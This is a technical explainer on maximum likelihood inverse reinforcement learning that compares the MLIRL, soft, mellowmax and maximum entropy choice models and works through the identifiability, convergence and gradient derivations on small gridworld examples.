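# Maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning with linear reward features, and how far its guarantees extend to general reward functions

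## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The answer takes the form of a reward, a number that scores each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the problem is to find behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The observed agent, called the expert or the demonstrator, may be a driver, an animal or a computer program.

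Much of the interest in inferring rewards comes from how hard they are to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently put a weight on each of these, and it looked easier to infer the weights from watching someone drive.

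The maximum likelihood approach treats reward inference as statistical estimation. It assumes a rule for how a demonstrator with a given reward would act, then picks the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. The fullest early account is Vroman's (2014) Rutgers dissertation, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### The decision problem, on a grid of six cells

Most IRL research models the demonstrator's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

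A small grid shows all of this at work. It is a cut-down relative of the five-by-five grid that Vroman uses for illustration.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | start (ground) | puddle | goal |
| **Bottom row** | ground | ground | ground |

The states are the cells, and an action moves the agent to an adjacent cell. Moves always succeed here, but experiments often use moves that can fail. In Abbeel and Ng's grid worlds, a move has a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. An agent that reaches the goal stays there permanently and collects its reward at every step. Let γ be 0.9.

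A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. Its value is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent following it can expect. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q in every state.

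A feature is a known numerical property of a state or of a state-action pair. The grid has three, "is ground", "is a puddle" and "is the goal", each equal to 1 in the cells it describes and 0 elsewhere. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features,

r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a)

where φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights. Suppose ground has weight 0, a puddle −2 and the goal 1. At the start, Q is 6.3 for stepping right into the puddle and 6.561 for stepping down, so the optimal policy walks around.

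We can check those two values by counting. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The policy's expected features are the sum of the features weighted by these counts. An agent that wades through the puddle reaches the goal at step 2 and stays, which makes 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1 discounted visits to the goal. An agent that takes the long way round arrives at step 4.

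| Route from the start | Ground | Puddle | Goal | Value with weights 0, −2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the puddle | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Around the puddle | 3.439 | 0 | 6.561 | 6.561 |

The last column is the dot product of the weights θ and the expected features. The value of any policy π under a linear reward is θ·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's expected features, so the value depends on the policy only through μ(π). Most methods for linear rewards rely on this identity.

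### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In the inverse problem, the observer has the whole MDP except the reward, as well as the features and a set of traces. A trace, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of the demonstrator's states and actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains the traces, or the demonstrator's policy where that is available, but this definition leaves the meaning of "best explains" largely open.

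Suppose an observer sees one trace, in which the demonstrator takes the detour around the puddle. The weight of ground is fixed at 0 and that of the goal at 1. If the demonstrator acts optimally, the detour must be worth at least as much as the puddle route, which requires a puddle weight of −1.71 or lower. Weights of −2 and −12 both fit, and more traces of the same walk would not distinguish between them.

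A constant reward is a worse case, because it is consistent with any behaviour. The feature counts in each row of the table above add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), as they do for every other policy. If all three features have the same weight c, every policy therefore has value 10c and is optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all the settings they studied. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same point with a reward of zero everywhere.

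Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has a solution that is unique and stable, and by that standard, as Vroman notes, estimating a reward from behaviour is ill-posed. Collecting more data does not cure it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that the reward stays undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. An IRL method therefore needs some further criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit, and the choice of criterion is largely what distinguishes one method from another. (How much a noisy demonstrator gives away that a perfect one does not is a separate matter, with formal limits of its own.)

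### Recovering the reward or recovering the behaviour

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the observer's goal. The observer may want to recover the reward itself, or to find a policy that scores well under the demonstrator's reward, whatever that reward is. The second task is called apprenticeship learning.

Apprenticeship learning can succeed where reward recovery fails. Abbeel and Ng's argument takes one line. Let the learner's expected features be μ(π) and the demonstrator's μ_E. For any weights θ whose length is at most 1, the gap between the two policies' values satisfies

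|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

A learner that matches the demonstrator's features to within ε therefore matches the demonstrator's performance to within ε under every such reward, including the true one. The learner does not need to know which reward is true, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover it. On the grid, a learner that walks around the puddle does exactly as well as the demonstrator whether the puddle weight is −2 or −12.

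If a wall now blocks the bottom middle cell, the only way to the goal leads through the puddle, and the old policy of stepping down runs into a dead end. With a puddle weight of −2, wading across is worth 6.3, against 0 for staying on the ground, so the agent should wade. With a weight of −12, wading is worth −2.7, so the agent should stay on the ground. The original trace is compatible with both weights. Being able to handle such changes is a main reason for inferring the reward. Arora and Doshi, following an argument of Stuart Russell's, write that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas a reward carries over. This is true of the demonstrator's actual reward, but if a reward merely fits the old traces, any errors in it carry over too.

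The two aims also need different error measures. Arora and Doshi advise against measuring the distance between the learned and the true reward. Doubling every reward or adding a constant can increase that distance without changing the optimal policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour. They prefer to compare the values of the learned and the demonstrated policy under the true reward, a quantity they call the inverse learning error. This is the right measure for apprenticeship learning but too lenient for reward recovery, since a learner with the wrong puddle weight would have zero error on the original grid.

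### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is a general statistical method and much older than IRL. Take a coin with unknown probability p of heads, and suppose ten tosses give seven heads and three tails. The probability of that particular sequence is

L(p) = p⁷(1 − p)³

The likelihood is L treated as a function of p, with the data held fixed. A fair coin gives L(0.5) ≈ 0.00098 and a coin with p = 0.7 gives L(0.7) ≈ 0.0022, more than twice as much. Setting the derivative of log L to zero, 7/p − 3/(1 − p) = 0, confirms that the maximum is at p = 0.7. This estimate is the value of p that makes the observed tosses most probable. It doesn't prove that the coin is biased, because a fair coin gives seven heads in ten tosses fairly often.

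In IRL, the weights θ take the place of p, and the demonstrator's choices take the place of the tosses. We also need a link from weights to choice probabilities. The usual assumption is that a demonstrator favours actions with higher Q but does not always take the best one. In one common form of this assumption, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). Under a reward of zero, the demonstrator has no preference among moves, so the single trace around the puddle has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.04. Under the weights 0, −2 and 1, its probability is about 0.28. With a puddle weight of −12, it is about 0.56.

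So maximum likelihood rejects the constant reward, under which the recorded behaviour is no more probable than any other sequence of moves from the same cells. It also ranks a puddle weight of −12 above −2, though both make the detour optimal, because a demonstrator with a weight of −2 would have walked through the puddle nearly half the time. This ranking depends entirely on the assumed choice rule and on a single trace, which a demonstrator with a weight of −2 would still produce more than a quarter of the time.

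Vroman's own example works the same way. A demonstrator crosses the five-by-five grid to the goal by a shortest path that misses every puddle. The demonstrator might have taken this path by chance, since many others are equally short, but the path is more likely if the demonstrator meant to avoid puddles. The fitted reward is highest for the goal and lower for puddles than for ground cells. Under that reward, the demonstrated path has probability 0.1662.

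### From bus engines to MLIRL

The inverse problem has origins in both control theory and econometrics. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control in 1964 and solved it for systems with a one-dimensional input. Econometricians reached the likelihood version well before computer scientists did. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Rust used the case to demonstrate a "nested fixed point" algorithm, which *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, also by Rust, describes as computing maximum likelihood estimates for a wide class of Markov decision problems with discrete choices. An inner loop solves the decision problem for a candidate set of parameters, and an outer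 loop searches for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable.

Russell (1998) gave the problem its name in machine learning, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Vroman, Russell also sketched a method, which was to write the likelihood of the behaviour as a function of the reward parameters and maximise it by gradient ascent. Vroman calls this conceptually very close to the algorithm in Vroman's dissertation. Russell's next paper on the subject, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, written with Ng, instead used linear programs. These choose the reward under which deviating from the demonstrator's policy for a single step loses the most value, with a preference for small rewards. Two of the paper's three algorithms need the demonstrator's entire policy, and only the third works from a finite set of traces.

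Abbeel and Ng's method of 2004 minimises the distance between the learner's expected features and the demonstrator's. Several alternatives followed within a few years, and Vroman's survey sets out what each optimises:

- Maximum margin planning, by Ratliff and colleagues in 2006, looks for weights under which the demonstrated policy beats every other policy by a margin that grows with how different the other policy is.
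- Bayesian IRL, by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, starts from a prior over rewards, updates it on the traces and minimises the expected error of the estimated reward, which leads to the mean of the posterior.
- Policy matching, by Neu and Szepesvári in 2007, tunes a reward until the resulting action choices come as close as possible to the demonstrator's.
- The game-theoretic method of Syed and Schapire, also from 2007, maximises the learner's advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable reward.

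In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues objected that many different mixtures of policies can match the same features, and that Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method gives no principled way to choose among them. They chose the distribution over paths that has the most entropy among those matching the features, which makes it the least committed. Fitting this distribution is equivalent to choosing the reward weights that maximise the likelihood of the traces. They applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. A later version for environments with random transitions, maximum causal entropy IRL, had become the most popular formulation of IRL by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

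*Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate, Subramanian and Littman, 2011) introduced MLIRL, an algorithm that uses gradient ascent on the reward weights to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's individual action choices. Vroman's 2014 dissertation expanded on it and made two claims about learning from a single demonstrator. The first is that, for rewards linear in known features, maximum likelihood "quickly and successfully identifies the unknown reward function" from traces of optimal or near-optimal behaviour. The second is that, for rewards that are a general function of the features, an extended version is competitive with existing methods for the same class of functions and learns the right rewards in some cases no earlier method had covered.

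Both claims are about rewards, but the experiments behind them mostly measure how much reward a policy derived from the estimated reward collects. Vroman says the dissertation treats IRL as a means to apprenticeship learning. High scores are direct evidence that the learner behaves well in the environment where it was tested. They are weaker evidence that it found the right weights, because observed behaviour can't distinguish −2 from −12 until a wall is added to the environment.

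## Turning a model of the demonstrator into a likelihood

To compare candidate weights θ, we need the probability of each recorded trace under each of them. The demonstrator's policy π_θ gives the probability of every action, and the transition probabilities T give the probability of every next state. The probability of a trace s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is their product:

P(trace) = P(s₀) × π_θ(a₀|s₀) T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π_θ(a₁|s₁) T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

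Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with three parts:

log P(trace) = log P(s₀) + Σ log T(s′|s,a) + Σ log π_θ(a|s)

The starting state and the transition probabilities don't depend on the demonstrator's reward, so the first two parts are the same for every θ and can't affect which θ comes out on top. That leaves

L(θ) = Σ log π_θ(a|s)

where the sum runs over every state-action pair in every trace. On the six-cell grid, with weights 0, −2 and 1, the demonstrator makes the four moves of the detour with probabilities 0.565, 0.800, 0.725 and 0.847. Their product is the 0.28 given earlier, so L is −1.28.

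The transition probabilities still affect π_θ through the action values, because the demonstrator plans with them. An observer who wrongly believes that moves never fail will therefore compute the wrong choice probabilities. An observer who has to estimate T from the same traces must also keep the middle part.

Some authors weight the terms of the sum. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the term for step t by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a choice 22 steps after the first counts about a tenth as much. Vroman weights all choices equally, which gives the log-likelihood in the strict sense.

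Everything now depends on π_θ. The literature offers four main models of how a demonstrator with weights θ would act.

### Boltzmann choice on optimal action values

The calculations on the grid use the simplest model, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), with Q the optimal action value. Its general form, the Boltzmann rule, adds a factor β:

π_θ(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

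The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. With β = 0, all actions are equally likely. At the start of the grid, the demonstrator steps down with probability 57% when β = 1 and 93% when β = 10.

The rule gives every action some probability, so a single mistake does not make a trace impossible. Mistakes that lose more value are also less likely. Some evidence suggests that people choose this way. Asadi and Littman (2016) report in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers very often use the rule to analyze choice experiments, and that it forms part of the most accurate predictor of human decisions in normal-form games. Players in those games choose once and simultaneously, so the evidence supports the choice rule but reveals little about how people value the future when they have many choices ahead.

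The model seems odd because its demonstrator can make a mistake at any step, yet values each action as though it would never make another. The likelihood also has no derivative wherever two actions tie for the highest value, because the maximum in the Bellman equation has a kink there.

### MLIRL's averaged action values

MLIRL keeps the Boltzmann rule but changes the values it works on. Where the Bellman equation takes the maximum over next actions, Vroman takes an average, weighted by the probabilities with which the demonstrator would choose them:

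Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σ π_θ(a|s) Q(s,a)

Computing values from the values of successor states in this way is called a backup. Vroman justifies this backup by noting that it makes the likelihood infinitely differentiable, which suits a gradient method. It also makes the demonstrator more coherent because, if the equations have a solution, Q is the reward that the demonstrator can expect given that it will keep making mistakes. For example, a narrow strip of ground between two puddles is worth less to this demonstrator than to one that expects to make no mistakes.

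Vroman set β to 0.75 and left open whether the backup converges over an infinite horizon.

### Why the averaged backup can fail to converge

Value iteration starts from a guess and applies the backup repeatedly. With the ordinary maximum and γ below 1, it always converges to the same answer. The maximum is a non-expansion, meaning that it never changes by more than the largest change in any action value, so discounting shrinks the difference between any two guesses by a factor of γ in every round.

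The Boltzmann average can magnify differences in action values, so it is not a non-expansion. With β = 1, two actions worth 2 and 0 have an average of 1.76. If the better action's value rises by 1, to 3, the average rises by 1.10, to 2.86, because the better action is now worth more and also gets more of the weight. With two actions per state, the largest magnification is a factor of about 1.2, so convergence is still guaranteed when γ is below about 0.83. Above that, discounting may not offset the magnification.

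A single state is enough to show what can go wrong. Let staying pay 0.2 and lead back to the same state, let leaving pay nothing and end the trace, and set γ = 0.98 and β = 1. The equations then have more than one solution:

- If Q(stay) is 0.52, the demonstrator stays with probability 0.63. It expects to leave soon, so staying is worth little.
- If Q(stay) is 9.98, the demonstrator almost never leaves. It expects to go on collecting 0.2 for a long time, so staying is worth a lot.

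A third solution, near 2.99, is unstable. Value iteration reaches the low solution if it starts from zero and the high solution if it starts from the optimal values, so the same reward gives two different likelihoods for the same trace. As the reward for staying passes 0.30, the low solution vanishes and the probability of staying jumps from about 0.80 to nearly 1, a discontinuity that gradient methods handle poorly.

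Asadi and Littman published what they believed to be the first example of an MDP with two solutions of this kind. It has two states and γ = 0.98, and both solutions exist for a range of β. At β = 16.55, some updates moved the estimates further from both solutions, and progress between the two was extremely slow. They also ran value iteration with the Boltzmann average on 200 randomly generated MDPs. It failed to stop within 1,000 iterations on 8 of them, and 3 had more than one solution. These rates depend on how the MDPs were generated and don't carry over to grid worlds.

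Song, Parr and Carin (2018), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, showed that the values stay within a fixed range even when they never settle. In the limit they do not exceed the optimal action values, and they fall short of them by at most

γ(m − 1)/(1 − γ) × max{1/(β + 2), 2Q_max/(1 + exp(β))}

where m is the number of actions and Q_max the highest possible value. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, Q_max is 10. The bound is then 2.25 at β = 10, which is informative. At Vroman's β of 0.75 it is about 173, which is no use at all. Song and colleagues also tried the operator in deep Q-learning on six Atari games, where it generally scored higher than the maximum. But a game-playing agent only needs its values to rank the best action first. A likelihood depends on the size of the gaps as well.

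Vroman's experiments avoid the problem by running the backup a fixed number of times, which always gives a definite and differentiable result. Strictly speaking, the demonstrator in that model looks only that many steps ahead. Adding iterations may not make the result more accurate.

Asadi and Littman, the second of whom supervised Vroman's dissertation, proposed a replacement called mellowmax. For n actions and a parameter ω it is

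V(s) = (1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ωQ(s,a))]

Mellowmax approaches the maximum as ω grows and the plain average as ω goes to zero. It is provably a non-expansion, so value iteration with mellowmax always converges to a unique solution. In the stay-or-leave example with ω = 1, that solution has Q(stay) = 0.44. On the 200 random MDPs, value iteration with mellowmax always terminated, never had more than one solution, and took 201 iterations on average, compared with 232 for the Boltzmann average.

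They suggested using mellowmax in IRL, including the maximum likelihood version, but did not test it there. *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2021) objects that mellowmax's performance bound is unclear and that its parameter needs tuning for each domain. Neither objection matters much in IRL. The model is supposed to describe an imperfect demonstrator, so distance from optimal values is not a fault in itself, and free reward weights can serve the same purpose as the parameter (see the section on β below).

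### The soft backup of maximum causal entropy

Maximum causal entropy IRL leads to almost the same backup from a different starting point. In Gleave and Toyer's account, the demonstrator maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus, which pays it for randomising between actions. With a bonus of weight 1/β, the best policy satisfies

Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a))

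π_θ(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s)))

The last line is the Boltzmann rule again. The value in the middle line, log-sum-exp, differs from mellowmax with ω = β only by the constant (log n)/β. This constant cancels when we compare two sets of values, so this backup is also a non-expansion. It has one solution for any γ below 1, which varies smoothly with θ.

The four backups give quite different values even when a state has only two actions, worth 1 and 0, and β = ω = 1.

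| Backup | Value of the state |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 |
| Boltzmann average (MLIRL) | 0.73 |
| Log-sum-exp (maximum causal entropy) | 1.31 |
| Mellowmax | 0.62 |

Log-sum-exp exceeds even the maximum, because it includes the entropy bonus.

Econometricians derive these equations for a decision maker who makes no mistakes. In Rust's model of engine replacement, each action's payoff includes a random shock that the decision maker sees and the observer does not. The decision maker always takes the best action given the shocks. If the shocks are independent and follow a type I extreme-value distribution, the action probabilities from the observer's perspective follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, and the expected value of the best action is the log-sum-exp plus a constant. The likelihood is the same for a demonstrator who likes variety and for one who knows something the observer doesn't, so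 we can't determine from traces alone which kind of demonstrator produced them.

But the bonus is more plausible under some of these stories than others. If staying earns no reward in the earlier two-action example, still with γ = 0.98 and β = 1, it earns the same as leaving. The soft model nevertheless has the demonstrator stay 94% of the time, because only staying allows further choices. This makes sense for Rust's decision maker, who gets a fresh set of shocks to choose from at every step, but less sense for someone who merely makes mistakes. If such a person stayed half the time, fitting the soft model would give a reward of −0.68 for staying, whereas MLIRL's equations would give zero.

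In exchange, the soft model is mathematically the most convenient of the four when transitions are random. Zeng and colleagues note that its entropy term guarantees a unique optimal policy for every reward. For linear rewards, the entropy term also makes the log-likelihood concave, which helps with fitting.

### A distribution over whole traces

Ziebart and colleagues' model of 2008 has no choice rule for single steps. It assigns a probability to each complete trace. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

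P(trace) = q(trace) exp(R(trace)) / Z(θ)

Here R(trace) is the total reward along the trace, q(trace) is the product of the starting and transition probabilities, and Z(θ) is the normalizer that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The transition probabilities no longer drop out of the likelihood, because Z(θ) combines them with the reward.

The attraction of the 2008 model is that, in a deterministic environment, traces with equal reward from the same start are equally probable. Suppose three routes of equal reward lead to a goal. One goes left at the start, and the other two share a first step to the right and then divide. Boltzmann choice on optimal action values gives the left route a probability of one half and each of the others a quarter, while the 2008 model gives each route a third. The soft model also gives each a third, since the right-hand branch gains an entropy bonus of log 2,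 and Gleave and Toyer note that the soft and 2008 models are equivalent in deterministic environments. Equal probabilities seem right for a taxi driver who compares whole routes before setting off, but perhaps less so for a walker who decides at each fork.

When transitions are random, the 2008 model gets risk wrong. Suppose β = 1, there is no discounting, a safe action is worth 0, and a gamble is worth +3 or −3 with equal probability. Both actions have an expected value of 0, so the soft model predicts that the demonstrator chooses each half the time. In the 2008 model, the safe trace has weight exp(0) = 1, and the two gambling traces together have weight ½exp(3) + ½exp(−3) = 10.07, so the demonstrator gambles 91% of the time. The 2008 model also predicts that the demonstrator wins 99.8% of its gambles, although the observer knows the odds are even.

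The error comes from weighting each trace by the exponential of the reward it earned, regardless of whether that reward came from good choices or good luck. In the backup, the model replaces the expected value of the next state, Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), with log Σ T(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)), which is larger whenever the possible next states differ in value. Gleave and Toyer attribute the error to maximising the entropy of the whole trace. This is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

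The error carries over to the estimated reward. Suppose a demonstrator who is indifferent to risk takes the gamble half the time, and the observer knows the values of winning and losing and fits a weight for gambling itself. The correct weight is 0. Under the 2008 model, the fitted weight is −log 10.07 = −2.31, which lowers the predicted probability of gambling from 91% to 50%, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator dislikes gambling.

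Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed the causal version to handle information that arrives step by step. Its entropy counts only the demonstrator's choices, each conditioned on what the demonstrator could have known at the time. Snoswell and colleagues have since defended the older model by replacing its heuristic derivation for random transitions with a rigorous one. They showed that, among all distributions over traces that match the demonstrator's features, the model is the closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one that the transition probabilities alone would generate. But the closest distribution can still raise the probability of winning from 50% to 99.8%, so the derivation doesn't fix the problem with risk. The older model remains a reasonable choice where moves nearly always succeed, as they do on a road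 network.

### Why β and the scale of the weights cannot be separated

All the models have an inverse temperature β, which is 1 in the 2008 distribution above. The traces are not enough to estimate both β, which describes how careful the demonstrator is, and θ, which describes what it wants.

The likelihood depends on β and the weights θ only through their product, so no number of traces can determine them separately. For example, doubling every weight doubles the optimal action values, because they are discounted sums of rewards. Halving β then returns βQ(s,a), and therefore every choice probability, to its original value. The same holds for the Boltzmann average and for log-sum-exp, because when their equations are written in terms of βQ, β and θ appear only as βθ. In the 2008 model, the product appears directly because β multiplies the total reward.

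The usual solution is to fix β by convention. Weights of −3 fitted with β = 1 and weights of −4 fitted with Vroman's 0.75 describe the same behaviour, so we can compare weights from two studies only after multiplying each by its β. Ratios of weights don't depend on β. Comparing two drivers is harder. If one driver's fitted weights are twice as large as the other's, that driver may care twice as much about everything, or may care equally and be twice as consistent. To tell which, the observer needs information from outside the traces, such as the true size of one weight that influences the choices.

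### Estimating two weights from twenty walks

A small example shows the whole procedure. A walker must get past a puddle to reach a goal. The route around the puddle crosses 3 ground cells from start A and 5 from start B. The route through it crosses only 1 puddle cell from either start. The walk ends at the goal, where the reward is the same for every route. Let γ = 1 and β = 1, and let g and p be the weights of ground and puddle.

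An observer records ten walks from each start.

| Start | Value of going round | Value of going through | Went round | Went through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3g + goal | p + goal | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5g + goal | p + goal | 4 | 6 |

Each walk involves one choice and no luck. There are no later choices to average over, so all four models give the same probabilities once we know the start. The goal's weight cancels, and from A the probability of going round is

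P(round | A) = exp(3g) / (exp(3g) + exp(p)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3g − p)))

The log-likelihood has one term for each walk:

L(g,p) = 8 log P(round | A) + 2 log P(through | A) + 4 log P(round | B) + 6 log P(through | B)

As with the coin, the likelihood is highest when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies, if some choice of weights can achieve that. Here one can, because there are two frequencies and two weights. The log of the odds of going round is 3g − p from A and 5g − p from B, which gives

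3g − p = ln(8/2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

5g − p = ln(4/6) = ln(2/3) ≈ −0.405

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2g = −ln 6, so g ≈ −0.90. Putting this back into the first gives p ≈ −4.07. At these weights L is −11.73, compared with −13.86 for a walker who tosses a coin. Both logarithms are finite only because each start produced some walks of each kind.

The walker dislikes both kinds of cell, but dislikes a puddle cell about 4.5 times as much as a ground cell. That explains the switch between the two starts, because a detour of 3 cells is worth taking to keep dry and a detour of 5 usually isn't. With β = 2 the estimates would be −0.45 and −2.04, and their ratio would still be about 4.5.

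The fit is perfect, but it would have been for almost any pair of frequencies, so it is no evidence that the walker follows the Boltzmann rule. A third start would test the rule. If the way round from there crosses 4 ground cells, the fitted weights predict that 62% of walkers will take it.

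## Fitting the weights of a linear reward

Algebra was enough to fit the weights to the twenty walks because each walk involved a single choice. In most environments, changing a feature's weight changes the value of every state from which the demonstrator can reach that feature, so the choice probabilities depend on the weights through the whole planning problem. No formula gives the best weights, so algorithms start from a guess and repeatedly adjust it in a direction that raises the likelihood.

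### MLIRL step by step

That direction is the gradient, the list of derivatives of L with respect to each weight. Gradient ascent adds the gradient, multiplied by a step size α, to the current weights. The difficult part is finding how the action values change with the weights, and MLIRL does this by differentiating the backup itself. Vroman starts from arbitrary weights and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the reward r(s) of each state from the current weights. Set V(s) = r(s), so that the derivative of V(s) with respect to weight θⱼ is the feature φⱼ(s).
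2. Run K backups. Each one updates Q, π and V by the equations given earlier, and updates their derivatives alongside them.
3. Add up log π(a|s) over all recorded choices to get L, and add up the derivatives of these terms to get the gradient.
4. Add α times the gradient to the weights.

The derivatives in step 2 follow from the ordinary rules of calculus:

∂Q(s,a) = φⱼ(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) ∂V(s′)

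∂π(a|s) = β π(a|s) [∂Q(s,a) − Σ π(a′|s) ∂Q(s,a′)]

∂V(s) = Σ [π(a|s) ∂Q(s,a) + Q(s,a) ∂π(a|s)]

where ∂ means the derivative with respect to θⱼ. Each backup carries information one move further. If K is 10, the weight of the goal has no effect on choices made more than 10 moves away from it, and those choices contribute nothing to its derivative.

Substituting the second line into the third gives

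∂V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [1 + β(Q(s,a) − V(s))] ∂Q(s,a)

If two actions are worth 2 and 0 and β = 1, the better action's derivative gets a weight of 1.09 and the worse action's gets −0.09. Making the worse action slightly more rewarding therefore lowers the value of the state, because the demonstrator then chooses it more often. This effect of the averaged backup can make gradient ascent move in the wrong direction, as an example below shows.

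### What one trace on a five-by-five grid determines

On the single trace from Vroman's five-by-five puddle grid, MLIRL reached the likelihood of 0.1662 given earlier. The shortest routes between opposite corners of such a grid have eight moves. For a route of that length, this likelihood corresponds to a probability of about 0.80 per move, compared with 0.25 for a random choice among four directions. Even a good fit can give a likelihood well below 1 here, because several shortest routes may miss the puddles and the three features give the demonstrator little reason to prefer one of them.

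Only the differences between the fitted weights of goal, ground and puddle are meaningful. Every cell has exactly one of these features, so adding the same number to all three weights adds that number to the reward of every cell, which changes no choice. The three components of the gradient therefore sum to zero, and the sum of the weights stays constant during the fit. If the random starting weights add up to 5, so do the fitted ones. We therefore can't tell from a fitted weight of −0.3 for ground whether the demonstrator dislikes ground.

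### The gradient compares observed and expected features

The soft model has a simpler gradient. The derivative of log-sum-exp is a plain average, so the extra bracket disappears:

∂V(s) = Σ π(a|s) ∂Q(s,a)

The derivatives of Q(s,a) with respect to all the weights then form a list with a direct meaning. This list is the expected features to go, F(s,a), the discounted sum of features that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and following π_θ from then on. For a single recorded choice, the gradient is

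∇ log π(a|s) = β [F(s,a) − Σ π(a′|s) F(s,a′)]

A recorded choice raises the weights of features that it leads to more than the average choice would.

Along a whole trace, most of these terms cancel. F(s,a) consists of the features collected now plus γ times those expected from the next state. If moves never fail, the term for the next choice subtracts exactly those expected features. For the cancellation to be complete, the term for step t must carry the weight γ^t, which is the weighting that Zeng and colleagues use. What remains is

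∇L = β [observed features − features expected under π_θ]

with both sides discounted. Zeng and colleagues prove the formula for random transitions too, with the observed features averaged over all the traces that the demonstrator might produce.

The twenty walks show the formula at work.

| | Ground cells | Puddle cells |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in the twenty walks | 44 | 8 |
| Expected when both weights are 0 | 40 | 10 |
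| Gradient at that point | +4 | −2 |
| Expected at the fitted weights, −0.90 and −4.07 | 44 | 8 |

Starting from zero, the first step raises the weight of ground, although its final value is negative. The walkers crossed more ground than random walkers would, so at first they seem to prefer it. A negative ground weight becomes necessary only after the puddle weight has fallen, to explain why most walkers from B still wade through the puddle.

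The gradient of the likelihood is zero at its maximum, so the fitted model's expected features equal the observed ones. Maximum causal entropy IRL chooses the policy with the most entropy among those that satisfy this matching condition. This problem has one constraint per feature, and a standard method solves it by attaching a multiplier to each constraint.

Zeng and colleagues prove that, when the reward is linear, the multipliers are the reward weights and choosing them means maximising the likelihood. Ziebart and colleagues had proved a finite-horizon version, and the new theorem covers discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. At the solution, the log-likelihood equals minus the entropy. The printed theorem omits the minus sign, but the sign is needed because the log-likelihood of discrete choices is never positive and their entropy is never negative. For the twenty walks, L is −11.73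 and the entropy of the twenty fitted choices is 11.73. An observer can therefore reach the same weights without assuming the maximum entropy principle, by assuming the soft choice model and maximising the likelihood.

### Updating the policy and the weights together

The exact gradient depends on how a demonstrator with the current weights would act. An algorithm that computes it must therefore solve the whole decision problem again after every change of weights, as Rust's nested algorithm did for bus engine replacement. This is manageable on a grid but takes a lot of computation for a simulated robot with many joints.

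Zeng and colleagues replace the two nested loops with a single one. Each round does the following:

- It computes the soft action values of the current policy under the current weights.
- It replaces the policy with one that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)).
- It samples one trace from the demonstrator and one from the new policy.
- It adds to the weights α times the difference between the two traces' discounted features.

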